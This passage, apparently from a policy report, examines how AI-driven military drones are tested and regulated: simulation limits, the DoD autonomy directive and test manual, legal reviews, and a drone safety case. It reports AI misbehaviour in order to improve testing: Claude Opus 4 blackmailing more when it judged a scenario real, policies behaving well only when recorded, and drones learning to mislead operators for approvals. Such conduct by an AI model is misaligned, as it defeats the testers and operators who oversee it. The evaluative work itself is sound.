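This works only if the runs differ from one another. If testers repeat ten scenarios 100,000 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the policy fails, they have run only ten distinct tests, and the limit is 26 per cent.

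The simulated runs also need a similar mix of conditions to real missions. Suppose a tenth of real missions take place at night but only one simulated mission in a thousand does. A million clean runs then include only 1,000 at night, so the upper limit on the failure rate at night is 3 in 1,000. The limit for all missions is 3 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the 3 in a million it would be if the mix matched.

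Some real missions will involve things that the simulator leaves out entirely, such as a new kind of jamming. If these are 1 per cent of missions, the simulated runs cannot exclude the possibility that the policy fails in all of them:

overall limit = 0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The guaranteed limit is therefore about 1 per cent, and a billion more runs would not lower it. This is a worst case, since the policy may well handle many of these missions. But 300 live missions without a failure, chosen at random from those the drone would actually fly, would provide the same guarantee.

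Testers also need evidence for the figure of 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of real missions contain something the simulator omits, they would have to examine about 300 real missions and find no such case. The calculation also assumes that the simulator is right about everything it includes. The Department of Defense distinguishes random uncertainty, which falls as samples accumulate, from constant errors in a model, which more runs do not reduce.

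Simulation is still very valuable when testers know what it leaves out. If the missing 1 per cent consists of missions with one kind of jamming, they can fly 300 live trials under that jamming. If all succeed, the policy fails in at most about 1 per cent of those missions, so these failures make up at most about 1 in 10,000 of all missions. Live testing alone would need about 30,000 flights without a failure to give the same assurance.

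### Why the best score is too high

Developers usually train many policies and keep the one with the best score, so that score tends to overstate how good the policy is. Suppose 1,000 policies would each win exactly half their fights in the long run, and developers rank them after 100 simulated fights each. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 66 per cent despite being no better than the others.

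The excess grows slowly with the number of policies, from about 1.5σ for the best of ten to about 4.9σ for the best of a million. Real policies also differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. If the true differences are as large as the measurement errors, about half of the lead is real.

Luck could easily explain why the seventh version of Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent scored 16 points higher than the sixth. The score is wins minus losses, which has a standard deviation of roughly 15 points over 300 fights.

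Developers can remove the effect of luck by testing the winning policy again in new fights, but the simulator's own errors will remain because they favour the same policies every time. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points from luck and 3 points from the simulator's errors. The best-scoring policy will then look about 19 points better than it is. New fights in the same simulator will remove about 14 of those points, but the other 5 will appear in every retest and look like skill.

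Training makes the problem worse than this example suggests. Choosing among finished policies can only favour advantages they happen to have, while training adjusts a policy thousands of times in whatever direction raises its simulated score. Training and testing in the same simulator therefore favours policies that exploit it.

The manual bans validating a model with its own training data, which prevents one mistake in building simulators. It does not ban the similar mistake of testing a policy in the simulator where it was trained. Such a rule would require a second simulator that developers seldom use, because testing there every week and keeping the versions that do well would also favor policies that benefit from that simulator's errors.

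### Systems that recognise a test

A language-model agent can sometimes tell from its instructions or surroundings that it is probably in a test. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs it described as real and 6.5 per cent of those it described as tests. If a model with the same rates recognised 80 per cent of its tests and took the rest to be real, testers would see blackmail in about 16 per cent of runs, while the rate in real use would be 55 per cent. More test runs would make the 16 per cent figure more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

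These rates are only illustrative because they come from one contrived scenario. Nobody has established how much recognising the test affected the newer results for GPT-6 Astra.

Flight-control policies like the Norwegian wingman's do not represent whether they are being tested. They receive numbers such as distance and speed, and the same numbers produce the same commands whether they come from a simulator or a real aircraft. Real sensor readings are noisier than simulated ones, so a policy may well behave differently in a real aircraft. But training only in simulation never rewards a policy for behaving well in tests and badly elsewhere, so it does not encourage that strategy.

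Some training arrangements could teach a policy to behave differently when it is being tested. The self-copying programs in Charles Ofria's experiment had no concept of a test, yet they evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment. If a drone's training penalised unsafe flying only when a recording device was switched on, and the policy could observe the device's status, the policy might learn to fly safely only while recorded. Testers can look for this by replaying the same flight data with the status changed and comparing the policy's commands. No published experiment appears to have measured such an effect in a flight policy.

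The danger is greater for language models that pass a commander's orders to a group of drones. Testers would have to closely match the wording of orders, the map data and the radio traffic to those of real operations, because an obviously invented village or an unusually quiet radio network could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

### Searching for failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to find a rare fault. Suppose 20 factors affect a drone's behaviour, such as wind, light and the enemy's position, and each has ten possible values. Trying every combination would take 10²⁰ runs, or about three million years at a million runs a second.

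Testers of ordinary equipment avoid this problem by choosing a good sample of conditions. Tyre engineers do not try every combination of road surface and temperature, because they understand the physics well enough to infer what happens between the conditions they test. Tate and Sparrow explain that this works when only a few factors matter, testers know which ones, and performance changes smoothly or testers know where it changes sharply. They argue that autonomous systems will generally not meet all these conditions. A small change in the light might make a neural network classify a truck as a missile launcher, even if tests in slightly brighter and slightly darker light gave no warning of the error.

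Tate and Sparrow recommend tools that direct testing towards scenarios where failure is likely. In one approach, *adversarial search*, testers choose a measure of danger, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft during a flight. A program runs some scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones, changes them slightly and runs them again. After many rounds it may find a collision that random runs would almost never produce. When Tate and Sparrow wrote, several such tools were in development, but none was part of the standard test kit.

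The method works best when danger increases gradually, because near misses then lead the program towards a collision. It would have trouble finding a failure that occurs only at one exact setting, with no near misses around it. It can also find collisions that happen only because of a fault in the simulator, so engineers have to check each finding in another simulator or, where it is safe, in a real aircraft.

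When a program searches for failures by deliberately picking bad conditions, the proportion of runs that fail doesn't measure how often the weapon would fail in use. Testers can correct for this if they know how common those conditions are. For example, if 50 of 10,000 runs in a certain kind of weather fail, and that weather occurs on one mission in 1,000, it would cause about 5 failures per million missions. If testers don't know how common the conditions are, they have found a fault but can't say how often it would cause a failure.

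Even a correct average is less useful against an intelligent enemy. A pattern of radar signals that confuses a drone might occur by chance once in a million missions, but an enemy who discovers it will create it on purpose. One confirmed failure can therefore matter more than a million successes, and adversarial search is closer to what happens in war than random sampling is.

Simulation's clearest advantage over live testing is that it can create conditions that live tests rarely or never produce. If an engine fails during an attack on one mission in 100,000, testers could fly for decades without seeing it happen. A simulator can start 10,000 runs at the moment the engine fails. If the drone recovers every time, engine failures it can't recover from should occur during attacks on at most about 3 missions in a billion, provided the simulated failure is realistic. Open-air tests also couldn't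 reproduce the dense air defences the F-35 had to be tested against, and DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* credits the JSE with making adequate testing possible.

Simulators are also good for catching faults that an update introduces, because testers can repeat the same scenarios before and after it. F-35 testers filed 17 deficiency reports on one software version in fiscal 2025, and according to DOT&E, many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. Even a simulator too inaccurate to predict a win rate can catch such faults at little expense.

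### Live trials and combat

Live trials can reveal problems that no programmer thought to model. According to the redacted test report quoted by POGO, the F-35's gun could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation. A simulator would reproduce these faults only if someone already knew about them and modeled them.

Live trials can also be unrepresentative. All the F-35A test flights used aircraft whose stealth did not meet the required standard, so the tests may have underestimated what a properly maintained F-35A can do. Crews also struggled to get four working aircraft into the air together and had to repeat some tests. The results are still informative because poor maintenance is part of real operations, but they make it hard to tell a weak design from a badly maintained aircraft.

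Open-air mock battles also rely on simulation, because crews don't fire real missiles at each other. Schmidt describes a system called Open-Air Battle Shaping that assesses each simulated shot in real time and removes aircraft counted as destroyed. If its missile model overstates a missile's effectiveness, the live results will too. The JSE's developers also use data from this system to validate their simulator, so an error in the missile model could make the simulator and the live results agree when both are wrong.

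Combat involves a real enemy, real jamming and real weapons, and the Department of Defense's manual lists it among the sources of live data for checking a simulator. The war in Ukraine is the obvious source of such data because both sides use drones in very large numbers. Combat data may help testers most by revealing what their simulators leave out. For example, a single recording can reveal an unfamiliar kind of jamming that even a million simulated runs would miss because the simulator doesn't include it.

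Success rates from combat are much harder to use. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and loses the video from 400 of them. If 480 of the other 600 hit something, the recorded hit rate is 80 per cent. The true rate could be from 48 to 88 per cent, depending on how many of the 400 unrecorded drones hit something. Video is also likely to be lost where jamming was strongest, which is where testers most need it.

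A hit may also be a mistake, because a video can show a drone striking a vehicle without showing whose vehicle it was, and an army under fire seldom sends someone to check. Units choose when to launch, so a drone used only in good weather will have a better record than one used in fog. People also fly most combat drones for all or most of the flight, so those drones' results provide little evidence about software that chooses its own targets.

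The enemy changes its methods as well. If it starts jamming a different frequency in June, a thousand successes in May might be a poor guide to performance in July. Testers can add the new jamming to their simulator and test the policy against it before the next launch, but the enemy may have changed its methods again by then.

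## Rules and reviews before a system is fielded

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The policy dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 version as the latest in March 2026.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security, a legal affairs site, described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, but the Department does not appear to have published a new text by early December. An unpublished revision may exist, but outsiders can check only the 2023 text.

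Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. How its safeguards work in practice will depend on the details of the new directive.

### What the directive requires

The directive covers both autonomous weapons and *semi-autonomous* ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must undergo rigorous verification and validation, as well as realistic tests. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input.

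The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", the requirement that comes closest to addressing the unwanted strategies that training can produce. The directive also defines an *unintended engagement* as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. That clearly covers a drone that fires on its operator. The head-on passes in the dogfight trials are harder to classify, because the agent attacked the right aircraft. Testers would have to classify them as a failure, which the directive defines more loosely as an inability to perform "as intended or designed", and whether they fit that definition depends on what had been written down as the intention.

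Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the plans for testing it. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The officials must then verify that the tests assessed reliability under realistic conditions, that someone will monitor the weapon in use, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

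The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming missiles and other equipment, and weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defensive weapons covers more than it appears to. The American Patriot system defends an area against missiles and aircraft under the supervision of its operators, so some of its uses resemble those the exemption describes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

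Whether the drone in Hamilton's story would be exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon depends on how its operator controls strikes. A drone that strikes only after the operator approves is semi-autonomous, even if it finds the targets, ranks them and chooses when to fire. A drone that strikes unless the operator objects is autonomous and normally needs the review. The rule therefore puts more scrutiny on the design in which removing the operator can increase the drone's reward. But it classifies weapons by how their designers intend them to work, so a drone whose policy had learned to win approvals with misleading camera angles would still count as semi-autonomous and would not go to the three officials for review.

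Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends on how much an operator approves at once. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a type of aircraft is too broad to count as a selected target. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous when its pilot approves a shot at one identified aircraft, and autonomous when the pilot approves attacks on a whole type.

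It is less clear whether the directive covers software that directs other weapons. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber tools, or systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which assigns targets to drones is selecting and engaging targets, and that the new directive should state this. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to an overhaul. In the case of the Pentagon's drone orchestrator competition, CSIS has the stronger argument, because a reviewer who examined each drone separately would miss a fault in the program that gives them all their orders.

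The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the section on testing, so the tests are still required, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that the results are good enough.

### A test manual that leaves out reinforcement learning

In operational tests, military crews use a weapon under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the procedures for testing AI this way, but it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The test office planned to extend the manual once procedures for these types had matured. As issued, it therefore has no procedures for reinforcement learning, the method used to train the Norwegian wingman and Lockheed Martin's dogfighter, or for the language models that might pass orders to a group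 of drones.

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets general Department of Defense policy for operational and live-fire tests, and Directive 3000.09 applies to a weapon regardless of how its software was trained. But a team that must test a learned flight policy has to work out much of the method itself.

The manual focuses on *supervised learning*, in which a network learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "truck" or "launcher". Developers train the network on one set of examples, and testers keep another set that the developers never see. A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed set of examples, because it produces its own data by flying. To apply the same principle, testers would have to withhold a simulator, or at least some of its opponents and scenarios.

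Other parts of the manual are easier to apply. Test planners must account for the same training inputs producing different models. The failed Norwegian training runs showed that approving a training method does not mean approving every policy it produces. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain a model, including during testing.

The manual also mentions *differential testing*, in which testers run similar programs on the same inputs and treat any difference in their outputs as a possible fault. Running one policy in two simulators applies the same idea.

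Developmental tests come earlier, while engineers can still change the design cheaply. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists emergent behaviour among the areas that testers should examine early to avoid costly rework. Like the document that recommends independent, government-owned simulators, it is a guidebook, so a programme manager who is short of time can treat its advice as optional.

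CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices discuss their performance measures with testers and operators early and keep revising them, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. For a learned policy, they should have this discussion before training starts. A pilot who hears that the planned reward counts only damage done can then object while the reward is still easy to change.

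### Fewer people to do the checking

The directive gives many tasks to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversaw the F-35's simulated trials. The office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and directs retesting after changes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support.

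Hegseth cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work, which he said affected how quickly the Department could deploy weapons. The Department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes.

It is hard to measure from outside how the staff cut affected test quality. The office kept publishing findings about the F-35, but readers cannot tell from these what the smaller staff had no time to examine. The same office also has to write the missing procedures for reinforcement learning.

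GAO found similar shortages elsewhere. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, so they could not rely on monitoring to catch faults. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the principles had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February.

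The organisation of testing may change again. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous weapons to start operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a provision in a Senate committee's defence bill that would give a similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The provision was not yet law.

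The Air Force already tests its own weapons through its Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC). This arrangement works if testers can report a failure without permission from the people who promised to deliver on time. A commander responsible for both the deadline and the test would have a strong reason to prefer an easy test.

### British rules and legal reviews

The UK's equivalent policy is Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, version 1.1 of the publication is dated 13 November 2024 and its standard is "appropriate human oversight". The wider British position is "meaningful human control", achieved through whatever human involvement suits the context. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

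All three phrases leave room for argument about what is appropriate, and all three concern the person more than the software. A supervisor can satisfy them by watching a drone closely and being able to stop it, which helps if he can see the fault. But he can see only the results of a badly chosen reward, and if the policy behaves well for 500 missions, he has little reason to suspect a problem.

Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the article, member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

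A review of this kind depends on the test results. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, so the lawyer needs to know how often the drone confuses them, and where. A drone that makes 98 per cent of its identifications correctly on average may make only 70 per cent correctly in towns. If the testers missed an unwanted strategy, the lawyer will have no evidence of it.

Article 36 does not prescribe a method, require states to publish their findings or create an outside body to check them. It also does not define how much a weapon has to change before it counts as new. That question was manageable when a change meant a different warhead, but no legal office could repeat a full review every time engineers changed the X-62A's agents.

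### What the rules would catch

| | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 (excludes reinforcement learning) | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the reward function | Not mentioned; relevant staff must be able to audit the technology | Not mentioned; contracts should give testers access to training methods | No |
| Tests for unintended strategies | Yes, in general terms | Testers must describe and record emergent behaviour | No test method prescribed |
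| Separate simulators for training and testing | Not mentioned | Separate test data, but no matching rule for simulators | No |
| Retesting after an update | Yes, as the test office directs | Yes, under criteria set by the programme | Only if the change makes the weapon new |

The missing reward function would be the easiest gap to close. Testers could argue that it counts as one of the training methods they are entitled to see, but the manual's example of such methods is the choice of settings like the discount factor. A contractor could hand over those settings but withhold the reward formula as a trade secret. The formula is short and reveals a lot. Anyone who read Lockheed Martin's could see, without running any fights, that its reward for shooting almost vanished at 800 feet.

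Testers should also ask for earlier versions of the reward formula, because a tester who saw only Lockheed's last version would not know that earlier ones had favoured attacks from behind.

The rules on emergent behaviour are too vague to ensure that testers search for it thoroughly. A team could run its planned scenarios, notice nothing odd and report that no such behaviour emerged. A stricter rule would require testers to give the agent opportunities to misbehave, for example by adding a command post and a radio mast that it can destroy, and to report how thoroughly they searched.

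The rules on retesting are the strongest, but they suit hand-written software better than learned policies. Under the directive, testers are to identify and test each new *operating state*, meaning a change in the variables that describe the system's status. A drone might have states for patrolling, attacking and returning home. If retraining teaches it to attack head-on instead of from behind, the list of states could stay the same, so testers would have to compare what the two versions do within each state. Pan and colleagues found that behaviour can change abruptly, which is a reason to do this even after a small update.

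The directive also requires a weapon's software to be quick to reprogram, which makes faults easier to fix but means more versions to test.

### The dispute over speed

Hegseth and the officials who work on defence against drones argue that slow approval leaves troops exposed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the task force in charge, who refuses to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the directive, a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. In it, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and says lawyers should finish their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. He reissued the guidance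 in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

CSIS argues more broadly that endless caution also has drawbacks. It says Russian forces already use fully autonomous weapons against Ukraine and gain experience with each attack, while the United States gains none by deliberating. CSIS also points to the burden of sending people. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. CSIS recommends experimenting now in American training exercises and building evaluation into the effort, which is compatible with most of what testers want.

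Delaying a weapon has a downside, which can be weighed against the value of further testing. Suppose a new weapon would save two lives a month, so that two more months of testing would mean four more deaths. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests would find a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, they would save five lives on average, which justifies the delay. At a 5 per cent chance, they would save only 2.5, fewer than the delay would lose. The decision therefore depends heavily on the chance of a hidden fault, which nobody knows before testing. That chance may be small for a gun that has already passed the same tests elsewhere, but it could be large for a newly trained policy.

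The memo's rule on repeated reviews has the same weakness. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An engineer can usually tell whether a change to a jammer matters, but testers often have to repeat the tests to find out whether retraining a network does. The memo also requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. If approvals need no such explanation, officials have a small but constant incentive to approve requests.

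A week after the White House ordered the new directive, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the opposite concern in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners, and asked how the Department would limit those risks if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the current directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security problems of these weapons. The Patriot shootings support Gallego's point about friendly forces, although people, procedures and software all contributed to those deaths.

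Some developers also think the technology is not ready. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence. His argument was about general-purpose models like Claude, and we can infer little from it about a small network trained only to fly, which fails in different ways.

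The Pentagon's position on full autonomy is not entirely settled. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes a possible future need for "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Other governments want binding international rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called in 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Cove notes that in September 2025, 42 states jointly told the UN's expert group that they were ready to begin negotiating from the group's draft. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

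UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations have since had several safeguards removed from the draft. These include requirements that a person verify a target identified by AI and that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably".

Those two words matter for learned software because a trained network can be predictable only in the narrow sense that the same inputs always produce the same command. The agent that made its crew nauseous by turning upside down may well have been predictable in this sense, but nobody had foreseen the turn. If the draft had required designers to foresee how a weapon would behave, states would have needed much better evidence about learned policies than any of them has published. However, a treaty would still depend on each state's own tests, and its wording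 would not improve a weak simulator.

### A safety case for a drone that needs approval

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike with a checklist, the developer must explain why each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, so critics can challenge specific parts of the reasoning.

A drone might search a marked area for missile launchers by day, propose each target to an operator and strike only after the operator approves. A learned policy flies it and points its camera. The directive would class this drone as a semi-autonomous weapon and exempt it from senior review, so the programme's own testers would probably be the main readers of its safety case.

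| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon cannot fire without an explicit approval for that target | A release circuit that the learned software cannot alter; tests with forged, late, repeated and ambiguous replies | Any route by which the software can create an approval or reuse an old one |
| A stop order or a lost link prevents any further weapon release | Tests on the real hardware, including live jamming | A stop order that has to pass through the learned software |
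| Training gave the drone no reason to remove, bypass or mislead the operator | The reward function and its earlier versions; simulations in which the agent can attack the operator or the link, or choose misleading views | A strike that scores without approval, or a reward that rises with the number of approvals whether or not they are correct |
| The drone's flying does not depend on simulator errors | Results from an independent simulator and from live flights | A large difference between them that engineers cannot explain |
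| Operators reject the wrong targets that the drone proposes | Trials with civilian and friendly vehicles, at a realistic workload | Operators who approve targets faster than they can examine them |
| Missions stay within the tested conditions | A geofence, limits on weather and light, and monitoring in use | New jamming, new decoys or a different type of target |

The first two claims are the easiest to prove because they concern simple hardware that engineers can inspect. Like runtime assurance, a release circuit limits what the drone can do, regardless of what it has learned. The circuit should block the weapon unless it receives a valid "yes", so an automatic reply like those GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated as permission would not be enough.

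Reading the reward formula is not enough to verify the claim about it. Requiring approval removes the incentive to kill the operator, but a drone that earns a point for every approved strike can still earn more by making doubtful targets look convincing. Testers can check for this by comparing successive versions of the policy. If the share of proposals that are approved rises during training but the share that are correct does not, the agent is learning to persuade the operator.

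Testing the drone and its operators separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose the team has to show that no more than 1 proposal in 2,000 leads to an approved strike on a wrong target. Testing the whole process would take about 6,000 proposals without such a strike. If the drone is tested alone and makes 300 proposals, all correct, the team can infer that at most about 1 per cent of its proposals are wrong. If the operators are then shown 60 wrong targets and reject them all, the team can infer that they approve at most about 5 per cent of wrong targets. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 2,000 from 360 trials, though with slightly less confidence.

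This saving is real only if the 60 wrong targets resemble the ones the drone would propose by mistake. If testers use school buses, operators will reject them all. But a drone that mistakes a truck for a launcher probably does so because the truck looks like one, and the operator sees the same picture. If operators approve half of these lookalikes, the limit rises to 1 in 200, ten times the figure in the safety case.

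A heavy workload can also make the claim false. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike by a single small drone takes three to six people, while the Pentagon wants one operator to direct many vehicles. If one person supervises ten drones and each proposes a target every five minutes, that person has an average of 30 seconds for each decision. Trials in which operators took as long as they liked would not support the claim under those conditions.

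After retraining the policy, the team would have to repeat the tests of its flying, its rewards and the targets it proposes. The evidence about the release circuit and the stop order would still be valid, provided the new software cannot alter either. Keeping these parts separate from the policy therefore reduces retesting after each update, which should appeal to people who want faster approval as well as those who want safer weapons.
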